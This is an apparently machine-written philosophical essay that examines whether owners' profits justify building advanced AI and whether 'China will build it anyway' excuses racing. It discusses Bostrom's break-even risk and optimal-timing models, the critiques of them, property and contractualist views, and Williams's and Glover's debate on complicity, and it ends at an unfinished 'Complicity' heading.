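# The argument that building AI is justified by its benefits to owners, and the reply that China will build it anyway

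## The argument from owners' gains and the China rejoinder

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as the most capable people. Some also aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The companies continue despite serious warnings. Many leading experts have signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

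People who defend building AI often rely on two arguments. The benefit argument starts from the benefits that advanced AI brings to its owners. The China rejoinder is the reply to critics that China will build the technology anyway if the United States holds back. Speakers tend to conflate the two, but they rest on different premises and require different evidence.

### The benefit argument

In numbered premises it runs as follows.

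1. Advanced AI brings its owners large benefits.
2. A large benefit is a reason to do what produces it, and that reason makes the act permissible unless a stronger moral reason opposes it.
3. No stronger moral reason opposes building advanced AI.
4. So building advanced AI is permissible.

"Owners" are those who hold rights to an AI system's profits or control over its use: shareholders, founders, employees with equity, and in some cases a state. A teacher whose pension fund holds a few shares in an AI company is an owner in this sense, though a very small one. A customer who pays a monthly fee is not an owner, even if she finds the product very useful.

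Profit is the most obvious benefit. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz calls it a major reason for the industry's turn to AI, since a company that can reproduce economically valuable mental abilities in machines stands to earn a great deal. Mateusz also describes a more recent motive based on power, the hope that whoever first acquires sufficiently powerful AI will get to decide the future of civilization. Some defenders also point to longer and better lives. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race but still lists cures for disease, slower ageing and much faster economic growth among the likely benefits of AGI that does what people intend.

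Longer lives would benefit more people than AI's owners, since a cure for Alzheimer's disease would also help patients who own no shares. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses such benefits to argue for accepting high risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, which here means judging an outcome by its effects on people who already exist and ignoring how many future people it allows to exist. Everyone now alive will die without superintelligence, so he compares developing it to dangerous surgery for a fatal condition. In many of his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting. When he posted the paper online, he cautioned that judging the best timing overall would require considering important factors that it leaves out.

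The beneficiaries in Bostrom's models are existing people in general. Someone who cites those models to defend an AI company's investors has replaced premise 1 with a claim about humanity. That may well be the better argument, but even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that the investors' own gains justify anything. Who makes the choice also matters, since a surgical patient normally agrees to the operation.

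Premise 2 is fairly modest. It yields a permission to build, not a duty, and most people accept something like it when a neighbour opens a bakery. This puts nearly all the weight on premise 3, which is a negative claim about every moral objection at once. A critic needs only one objection to succeed. The main candidates are these:

- Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, if systems escape human control, malicious people misuse them, or states go to war over them.
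- AI that can do most jobs could deprive people who live by their work of wages and bargaining power.
- Control over such systems could let a small group of owners or officials dominate everyone else.
- The people who bear the risk have not agreed to it, a complaint that the researcher Jacob Coxon put sharply when he left the industry in September 2026 and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*.
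- If some AI systems can suffer or have interests of their own, building and using them in large numbers could wrong the systems themselves.

### Three versions of the China rejoinder

The rejoinder is usually a stock phrase, such as "Meanwhile, in China", which has no particular author. *The AI 'Race'*, an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, treats "But what about China?" as a standard counterpoint in debates over slowing AI down. The reply normally comes from an American, though a Chinese official could say the same about the United States.

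A clear early example comes from an unnamed Microsoft executive quoted in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, an essay that evidently dates from the spring of 2023, when the AI agent AutoGPT was new. When a reporter from the news site Vox asked why the United States could not risk slowing down, the executive answered that Chinese institutions would not "slow down simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly", and compared the contest to the Cold War competition with Russia.

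That short answer contains at least two arguments: that American restraint would be useless, and that it would be dangerous. The Cold War comparison suggests the second. Other speakers add that China would build or use the technology worse. Each claim supports a different version of the rejoinder.

The futility version of the reply holds that China will build advanced AI at about the same time, and with the same risks, whatever the United States does. American restraint would then prevent no harm, so an objection based on harm would give no reason for it. The argument requires more than Chinese companies building AI now, because their progress must also be independent of American progress. If China would take five years longer without American advances to follow, American restraint would allow five more years of safety research and so would not be futile.

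ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes what it describes as a common intuition, that China would keep its pace and eventually take the lead if the United States slowed down. Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from the American models just ahead of them, so a slower American frontier would give them less to learn from. Mateusz observes that advocates of an AI race could argue that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China, but they more often claim that China would race regardless, which lets them avoid counting the provocation as a drawback.

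The worse-hands version is the claim that China would take less care over safety, or would use AI for worse ends such as surveillance and repression, so the United States should build it first even at some risk. This is in tension with the futility claim, because if American restraint changes nothing, it cannot make things worse. A speaker can hold both only by applying them to different harms, for instance by saying that an uncontrollable AI would be equally deadly whichever country built it, while an obedient one would be worse under Beijing's control.

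The worse-hands version also assumes, though speakers often leave this out, that American building would keep the technology away from China, or at least keep China far enough behind to limit what it can do. If both countries end up with advanced AI, the United States will have become another builder without stopping China.

People who fear that someone worse will build AI first do not always call for building it faster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a coordinated worldwide slowdown. According to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek summary of *Guardian* reporting, he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over authoritarian governments in the same proposal.

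In the security version of the rejoinder, a country without advanced AI would be at the mercy of a country that has it. An American or a Chinese strategist could worry about this without thinking the other's country worse than any other power. The extreme form of this argument assumes that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's 2014 term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit "complete world domination". A smaller lead would support a weaker form if it still allowed one state to coerce another.

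Politicians often have something smaller in mind. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Losing an edge is much less serious than China dominating the world, so a government can justify less risk to avoid it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a similar distinction in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that the United States can preserve a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence.

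Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the case for racing usually appeals to national self-interest. A moral case, at least on a view that counts everyone's interests, also needs the claim that one country's victory would be much better for the world. A defender of the security version might instead appeal to a right of self-defence, but would then need to argue that this right permits exposing third countries, and the country's own citizens, to a risk of catastrophe.

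The versions depend on different premises:

| Premise | Futility | Worse hands | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| China would build advanced AI even if the United States refrained | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |
| The harm in question would be about the same whichever country built it | Needs it | Must reject it for at least some harms | Does not need it |
| China would build or use AI worse | Does not need it | Needs it | Does not need it |
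| A lead in AI would let one country dominate or coerce another | Does not need it | Needs it only if domination is the feared misuse | Needs it |
| American building would reduce the danger | Does not need it | Needs it | Needs it |

The premise in the last row gets the least attention, though critics have challenged it. Nonzero argued that rapid AI development could throw American society into chaos while a more cautious China stayed stable, in which case wanting to beat China would itself be a reason for caution. Rendall and colleagues focus on the race between the two countries, which the United States could lose, and which could lead to war or to humans losing control of the AI. These arguments don't prove that American restraint would be safe, but a defender of the worse-hands or security version still has to show that building makes matters better, and predicting that China will build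 is not enough to show that.

### Racing, and two kinds of restraint

"If we refrain" can mean unilateral restraint, which is slowing or stopping alone, or joint restraint, which is doing so on condition that the rival does too. The Microsoft executive was answering a proposal for unilateral restraint, and the rejoinder is at least relevant to that kind of proposal.

"China will build it anyway" does not answer a proposal for joint restraint, because China would be restrained too. The defender would have to argue that China would refuse an agreement, or would sign one and cheat. There is some evidence that China is reluctant to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered American calls for a slowdown with the words "Development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.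 But the same panel of Chinese experts saw room for cooperation on safety, and a country that refuses to slow down on American terms might still accept a different agreement.

Building AI is also different from racing to build it. Racing means making it the overriding aim to develop AI before a rival, and giving up some safety to do so. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country with this aim will prioritize avoiding any rule or voluntary limit that might slow its own development, and trying to slow its rival's. A country can build advanced AI, even quite quickly, without adopting either priority. So even if the rejoinder excuses building AI, it might not excuse racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, so a country that races because it predicts China will race could help make that prediction true.

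### How the two arguments fit together

The rejoinder concerns premise 3 of the benefit argument. When a critic objects that building AI risks a catastrophe, the defender replies that the same risk, or a worse one, will exist anyway. If the reply works, this one objection loses some or all of its force.

Among the other objections, the reply that China will build AI anyway could have some force against the one about jobs, since Chinese competition might cost American workers their jobs even if American companies held back. It has less force against the objection about concentrated power, because an American company that builds AI may gain control over Americans that no Chinese company would have had. The objection about consent also remains, because China's willingness to take the same risk does not mean that anyone has agreed to let American companies take it.

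The rejoinder supports neither premise 1 nor premise 2, because owners play no part in any version of it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If national security justifies building AI, it could justify that programme as easily as a private company's, and a government programme need not have shareholders. So even a completely successful rejoinder would not settle who should keep the gains.

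### Which evidence bears on which premise

Company accounts, shareholdings and wage figures can settle much of premise 1, at least for the gains owners have made so far. The rest depends on forecasts. Whether such gains can justify risks to other people and whether an act is excusable when someone else would have done it are questions for moral theory. Experiments and surveys can show how readily people accept that excuse and what they do when it is available, but not whether it is a good one.

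The claim that China would carry on alone requires evidence about China's spending, regulations and official statements, and about how far its laboratories depend on American work. The claim that a Chinese lead would be worse is a comparison, so evidence about American conduct matters just as much. Game models can help assess the claim that building first makes a country safer by showing what two rational governments would do given certain payoffs, but the modeler has to supply those payoffs. Earlier technologies, especially nuclear weapons, provide cases in which a government built something because it feared a rival and historians could later check what the rival was doing.

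The record of AI policy since 2023 shows who uses the rejoinder and against which measures. This helps in judging their motives, but a lobbyist with money at stake may still be right about China.

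## Whether gains to owners can justify risks to others

Profit is a good reason for a company to build something, but the benefit argument's third premise is that no stronger moral reason opposes building advanced AI. That premise is difficult to defend because the owners would collect the profit while everyone would share the danger. An owner could try to defend it by appealing to ethical egoism, property rights, or the economist Milton Friedman's account of what managers owe to shareholders.

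### Egoism, property and shareholders

Ethical egoism is the view that each person ought to do whatever is best for themselves. If egoism is true, an owner who expects to gain from AI needs no further justification, and harm to strangers matters only if it affects her. But egoism also applies to everyone else, so a nurse who owns no shares and might die in an AI catastrophe ought to do whatever she can to stop the owner. The owner can therefore explain her own choice, but she has no argument that the nurse has reason to accept.

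Egoism may not even favour the owner's choice. An AI that killed everyone would kill the shareholders too, and someone who is already rich has a lot to lose and may not get much happier with another billion dollars. Most people reject egoism anyway. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought we can all recognize some minimal duty to people facing starvation or early death from preventable disease "if we are not simply ethical egoists".

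Property rights are a more respectable defence, but they have never included a right to hurt people with what you own. The owners did pay for the chips and the engineers' time, and other people have no obvious right to tell them what to do with the result. Yet even Robert Nozick, who defended property rights about as strictly as any modern philosopher, observed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that owning a knife lets you leave it wherever you like except in someone else's chest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he later wrote that a society should coercively demand only respect for negative rights, which are claims that other people leave us alone and do us no harm. An owner could use this view to object to sharing profits with the poor, but not to justify exposing them to a risk of death.

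Friedman's doctrine limits the pursuit of profit more than people tend to remember. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. On his view, a manager is the shareholders' employee, so when he spends company money on a good cause he is spending theirs. Luigi Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, calls the essay a crucial milestone in a debate over shareholders and other stakeholders that goes back to the early 1930s. But Friedman also required managers to keep to the basic rules of society, both those in law and those "embodied in ethical custom" (quoted in DBx, 2019, *Quotation of the Day*, a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek).

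Friedman's doctrine is about what managers owe to shareholders, and it assumes that others, mainly the legislature, have decided how much harm a company may do to outsiders. He lists avoiding pollution among the catchwords of the businessmen he mocks. He thinks they shouldn't spend more on it than the law requires or the company's interest favours.

That is a sensible division of labour when legislators understand the pollutant. It works less well when the technology is new, the law doesn't yet address its risks, and the company knows more about the danger than any regulator. Most of the restraint then has to come from ethical custom, which is fairly strict about risking strangers' lives for money. A follower of Friedman might answer that voters, not companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable. But that is an argument for legislation, and a company that relies on it can't consistently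 oppose the legislation.

### Whether the winners could pay the losers

Economists can weigh one group's gains against another's losses without deciding who deserves what. Suppose an AI product is worth $100 million to its owners and costs the workers it displaces $60 million in wages. The product passes the hypothetical compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, because the owners could pay the workers $60 million and still be $40 million ahead. It passes even if the owners pay nothing and leave the workers $60 million worse off. It passes the actual compensation test only if the owners do pay the workers. If they pay $70 million, for example, they keep $30 million and the workers end up $10 million better off.

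Hypothetical compensation can't justify much by itself, since a thief who gets $100 of enjoyment from a bicycle that its owner would have sold for $60 also passes the test. The test's defenders usually have in mind a long series of policies, in which the people who lose from a new road gain from a new railway, so that everyone comes out ahead over a lifetime. This is less plausible for AI if the same people own the systems each time and the same people lose the work, which would have to be checked against wage and shareholding data.

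Death is much harder to compensate for than lost wages. Suppose, generously to the developers, that everyone on Earth would accept a 1 percent chance of death for $10,000. Compensating eight billion people would take $80 trillion, so the owners would need to gain more than that to pass even the hypothetical test. The price also depends on how badly people need money. Someone desperate might accept $500, which makes it look cheaper to endanger poor people than rich ones.

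Paying people afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the dead can't collect compensation, and if AI kills everyone, no owners will be left to pay it. A developer who wanted to compensate people for a risk of extinction would have to pay everyone in advance.

### Risk without consent

Reason's review of Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* describes the book's chapter on risk as a partial theory of acts that might violate someone's rights. In it, Nozick asks why we shouldn't permit any act as long as whoever does it pays for the damage. Part of his answer is that people would live in fear if anyone could break their arms and then compensate them, and those who worried for years but were never attacked would get no compensation for their worry.

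Nozick's main principle of compensation requires those who forbid a risky activity to compensate the people they stop. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he thinks the dominant protection agency in an area may forbid people who refuse to join it from enforcing their own rights, because this puts their neighbours at great risk, but the agency must then compensate them. An AI company might like this principle, since it seems to imply that a government that bans superintelligence owes the company money. But Nozick limited it to ordinary activities that are important in people's lives, such as driving, which a person with epilepsy may have to give up for the safety of others. He excluded playing Russian roulette on an unwilling victim. Whether building superintelligence is more like driving or Russian roulette depends mostly on how likely it is to kill people.

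Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would be too strict. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them. But the danger to any one pedestrian is small, nearly all pedestrians also ride in cars or buy goods that come by truck, and the law makes drivers carry insurance. None of these conditions holds for a developer that could kill everyone and pays only its shareholders.

According to contractualism, a view the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person's complaint counts separately, so a million small conveniences don't add up to outweigh one death. Contractualists disagree about when to compare the complaints.

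One approach (ex ante) compares people's prospects beforehand. Aircraft occasionally fall on people, but the chance that one will fall on you is tiny and cheap travel is useful, so your prospects are better with aviation than without it. The other approach (ex post) compares how people actually fare. Sooner or later a plane will kill someone on the ground, and her complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about having to pay more for travel. The ex post approach could therefore rule out nearly everything. The ex ante approach has the opposite fault of permitting too much. It could allow doctors to pick one person in a million by lot and kill her in an experiment that cures everyone else's headaches, because each person's prospects might improve slightly.

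The benefit argument fails on either approach if only the owners gain. Someone who owns nothing faces a risk of death for no benefit, so her prospects are worse beforehand and she has a decisive complaint if things go wrong. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that AI would benefit the people it endangers.

### Bostrom's break-even risk

Bostrom's 2026 paper tries to show how large those benefits could be. Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let p be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises a person's life expectancy if

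(1 − p) × life expectancy after a successful launch > life expectancy without AI

which means that p must be less than 1 minus the second life expectancy divided by the first.

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy without AI at 40 years, since people live to about 73 on average and the median age is a little over 30. To estimate life expectancy with superintelligence, he supposes that it cures ageing, so that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. That gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

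The arithmetic is right, and 40 years is a fair approximation. The 1,400 is what makes the answer so extreme. Bostrom considers it conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but he works out a case with a gain of only 20 years as well. With no change in the quality of life, break-even then falls to 33 percent, which is still a very large chance of killing everyone. The same formula gives quite different answers for different people:

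| Person | Years left without AI | Years left after a successful launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's average person | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Someone who gains 40 years | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Someone who gains 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| An old person who gains 20 years | 5 | 25 | 80% |
| A child who gains 20 years | 70 | 90 | 22% |
| Someone who never gets the treatment | 40 | 40 | 0% |

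Averages can hide these differences. Suppose one person in ten gets the full treatment and lives another 1,400 years, while the other nine get nothing and live another 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the break-even risk for the average is 77 percent. A planner who looked only at the average would accept up to a 77 percent chance of killing everyone, although nine people in ten had nothing to gain. This is the hypothetical compensation test applied to years of life instead of dollars, but the winners can't easily give some of their years to the losers.

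Bostrom doesn't argue in detail that the treatment would reach everyone, though it might well, as many medicines eventually do. He notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might get disproportionate profits and glory, but he leaves these questions outside the paper.

### Waiting for safety

Developers don't have to choose between now and never. In Bostrom's next model they can wait while safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. Waiting costs lives, because people go on dying at the usual rate, about 2.5 percent a year if life expectancy is 40. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

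p\* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before AI (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate of safety progress, which equals −ln(1 − g) if research removes a fraction g of the risk each year. Delaying the launch a little for more safety work increases expected years of life while the risk is above p\* and reduces them once it is below p\*.

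For an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Bostrom points out that very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. Fast research soon makes the danger small, while very slow research adds little safety as people die waiting. Delays are longest when progress falls between these extremes. The last column shows that even the best-timed launch can carry a 19 or 32 percent chance of killing everyone, because in this model waiting longer would do the people now alive more harm than good.

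Bostrom then gives distant years less weight, which reduces the value of a very long life and favors waiting longer. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year and research removing 10 percent of the risk annually, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after AI would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. People may also value their first extra decades more than later centuries, and allowing for that makes the best launch date later.

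A more realistic model separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. Researchers can learn much more once they have the real system to test, so safety progress is fastest just after AGI is built. In many of the model's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the model also includes safety tests, the launch date is no longer fixed, and developers launch soon if the system keeps passing or hold back if it keeps failing.

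Other medical progress would greatly affect how long it makes sense to wait for AGI. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years without AGI, waiting 50 years for AGI might make sense, since most of them would still expect to be alive then.

Giving priority to the worse off favors an earlier launch. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a catastrophe and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier date than healthy and comfortable people. Bostrom considers the opposite view, that about seventy years make a full life and the young have the stronger claim to reach it, which would make the best delay considerably longer. He rejects it because extra years look less valuable after seventy mainly because of illness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. But the argument from priority works only if the worse off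 receive the cure. If AI's benefits went first to the rich, a planner who gave priority to the poor would have a reason to delay.

Bostrom warns that the paper leaves out important factors, and he says in its conclusion that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the timing of AGI the way he assumes in his models, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm, such as pushing the work into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

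### Why selfish developers accept more risk

The value of p\* depends on what a person cares about. Suppose again that research removes 10 percent of the risk each year. Someone who cares only about their own survival should launch when the risk has fallen to 19 percent if they expect to live another 40 years, or to 54 percent if they have eight years left. Someone who cares about the survival of humanity, and thinks that without superintelligence humanity has a 0.1 percent chance each year of dying out from some other cause (m₀ = 0.001), should wait until the risk is below 1 percent, even if superintelligence would remove all those other dangers.

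The selfish 40-year planner therefore launches at about twenty times the risk that would be best for humanity's survival. As a result, safety research can lead a developer to launch too early. If a new technique cuts the risk from 25 to 15 percent, a developer who accepts risks of up to 19 percent will launch instead of waiting, although 15 percent is still far too high for humanity.

Money has a limited effect on the developer's threshold in this model. With a 3 percent discount rate, the threshold is 15 percent if AI would only lengthen his life, and 25 percent if it would also make his life twice as good. It never rises above 34 percent, however rich he becomes, because a larger gain also gives him more reason to wait until he can secure it. But this assumes that the gain will still be available later, and a developer who expects a competitor to take it has less reason to wait.

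The owner's position looks much worse if AI doesn't lengthen lives. Suppose AI makes the owner's life twice as good without lengthening it, and does nothing for anyone else. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the owner gains on average as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 50 percent, while everyone else loses on average at any risk above zero.

### Objections to Bostrom's case

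In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the paper, though he ranks Bostrom among the greatest influences on his views about AI. He objects first that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that the far future matters. If humanity dies out, everyone who might have lived later loses the chance to live, and the paper's models don't count that loss.

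Bostrom has said in online discussion that he wouldn't argue that this person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that governments in practice give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. He is probably right about governments, but giving future people little weight is very different from not caring whether any exist.

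Even a small concern for later generations changes the results a great deal. If the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch for people now alive is after about 9 years, when the risk is 32 percent. If those people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at 16 percent. They could therefore halve the risk of extinction and still live almost 700 years on average. Someone who thinks that future people matter at all has a strong reason to prefer the longer wait.

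Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He suggests that an ordinary person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because old people who love their grandchildren should want a later launch while young people who love their parents should want an earlier one. This leaves out people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

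Bostrom also accepts that most people dislike gambling with their lives. He observes that few would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, and he represents this reluctance with a curve from health economics. But if the choice is simply between building AI now and never building it, without discounting, the curve lowers the break-even risk only from 97 to about 93 percent. If Häggström is right about how ordinary people would answer, the curve captures very little of their reluctance. Häggström offers no survey as evidence, though it would be surprising if many people accepted odds like those.

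Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 32 percent of people so that the rest can live for centuries. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, though it is arguably better because it leaves survivors who can have descendants. Bostrom replied online that the simple model is meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under certain assumptions, not that any level of risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match, and that killing some people for certain produces very unequal outcomes.

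These replies are reasonable, but if the difference between killing people and allowing them to die matters, comparing life expectancies is no longer enough to determine whether a launch is permissible. A developer who launches a system that might kill everyone is doing something to other people, and "allowing technology to progress" seems to understate this.

Häggström's third objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström insisted on informed consent in a 2025 paper. He concedes that requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a compromise, since a majority can't consent on behalf of the minority. But democracies impose other risks in a similar way on people who voted against them, and a global majority's consent is much more than any company has obtained.

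A defender of Bostrom could reply that sick people never consented to a delay either. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and a ban would take away what might be their only chance of survival. That is a serious harm, and a vote would give those people a say, but the harm doesn't give a developer permission to act without a vote. Bostrom's surgery comparison explains why someone might want a risky operation, but not why AI companies may consent to it on everyone else's behalf.

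Häggström also suspects that Bostrom's disclaimers let him advance a reckless policy while denying responsibility for it. This seems only partly fair, because Bostrom states the paper's limits in its subtitle and abstract and repeats them at the end. Still, he writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison for developing superintelligence, and busy officials will remember that sentence more easily than the assumptions behind it.

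### Who should keep the gains

Even if building superintelligence is permissible because it would save so many lives, it doesn't follow that the owners may keep whatever they earn from it. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, by which they mean those that transform many parts of life and can be expected to do enormous good.

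Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlen family of barber-surgeons in London developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. To protect their business, they kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, and doctors elsewhere went without it until a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent royalty-free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the design has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

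Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's case rests on five arguments, each with a gap that they hope the others will fill. The first is that people have human rights to goods such as health and education, which increasingly depend on technology. This gives the very poor a strong claim, but only until their basic needs are met. The second is that a developer who can do something extraordinarily good at little sacrifice ought to do it, as a matter of beneficence. Developers can object that building AI is very expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with the possible benefit, though they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute size of a sacrifice always matters.

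The third argument is that where a child is born is a matter of luck, and sharing technology is one way to reduce the resulting unfairness. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. A sceptic may agree that this is unfair but deny that AI companies have a duty to fix it. The fifth argument is that they do have a duty, because the rules of world trade and finance bind everyone and work badly for many poor countries, and companies that profit under those rules owe something to the people the rules harm.

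The fourth argument bears most directly on property. AI developers depend on centuries of mathematics and science, on publicly funded education and research, and on data that other people produced. Nozick denied that someone who merely receives a benefit from a public good has to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers do more than receive it, because they use public knowledge on an industrial scale to make products to sell. They admit it is hard to show that every farmer and small child has contributed. Since nobody can measure each person's contribution, they think the practical answer is to share the benefits widely.

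The paper doesn't call for equal shares. It accepts that inventors deserve a fair return for their effort and investment, and that large contributions may earn larger rewards, but it rejects the claim to exclusive benefit. It doesn't insist on one method of sharing. Free access, ordinary sales at prices people can afford, public services and a worldwide trust that pays out part of AI's profits could all help, though the paper argues that markets alone probably wouldn't be enough. A company could therefore claim that it already meets its duty by offering a free chatbot, and the paper doesn't say how much would be enough.

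They also suggest that developers might owe people around the world payment because advanced technology can expose them to danger, but they don't develop the point. It would strengthen the case for sharing, since people who never use an AI system may still face the risk that it kills them. But a share of the profits would reach them only if the gamble succeeded, so a company that promised one would still need a separate reason for taking the risk.

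## Whether "someone else will build it" is an excuse

If owners' gains can't justify endangering strangers, a developer needs another reason for taking the risk. The usual reason is that someone else would take the risk anyway. Philosophers have argued about this excuse since the 1970s, mostly with weapons research in mind.

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that George's refusal won't make the laboratory go away, and that the job will go to another young chemist who doesn't share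 his scruples and will probably push the research harder.

The older chemist uses both the futility and the worse-hands versions of the excuse. The laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and its research will go faster without him. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would therefore tell George to take the job.

### Whether it matters who does the harm

Williams doubts that this is the right answer. He complains that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George would be helping to make chemical weapons, and the other chemist's willingness to make them doesn't change that. An AI company that might kill everyone is in the same position, whatever its competitors are doing.

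Williams's other example is harder. A captain in a small South American town is about to have twenty captives shot as a warning to protesters. He offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, a foreign visitor, shoots the other one himself. The captives beg Jim to accept. Williams allows that Jim perhaps should, but denies that this is as obvious as utilitarians claim.

Another British philosopher, Jonathan Glover, is much less sympathetic to refusing. His *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003) is a Polish translation of "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which he published in 1975. In it, he calls Williams's alternative the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark in his Nobel lecture that a brave man may have to let the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that people who follow this principle keep their own hands clean while others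 will probably suffer for it.

He illustrates this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An old woman's only good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel starts to pull her out of a lake of fire with the onion, but when other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers. The onion breaks and she falls back in. Glover thinks the moral would apply to Jim if he refused to shoot because he had read Williams and wanted to preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives. If Jim simply couldn't bring himself to do it, Glover would think a fine trait of character had too strong a hold on him.

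Glover seems right about Jim, mainly because of the nineteen survivors and the captives' pleas. An AI developer has a weaker case. The captain has told Jim what will happen if he refuses, while the developer has to guess what its rival will do, and the people in danger haven't begged it to build anything. Still, if building AI made everyone safer, it would be odd to refuse just so that somebody else would be to blame. Perhaps the most plausible use of Williams's point is to require anyone who personally creates a danger to show that the alternative is clearly worse, not just slightly worse on a shaky estimate.

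*But it will happen anyway*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, considers what the excuse means for a technology's critics. A technology isn't right just because people are sure to develop it and get used to it. But the prediction might give critics a reason to spend their time reducing the harm instead of campaigning hopelessly against it, at least if the technology is only moderately wrong.

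The post favors the reading that critics should be less confident, because many practices that once seemed repugnant now seem innocent. This is a fair warning about moral disgust, but it has little force against someone who fears that AI will kill people, since getting used to a machine doesn't make it safer.

### Complicity

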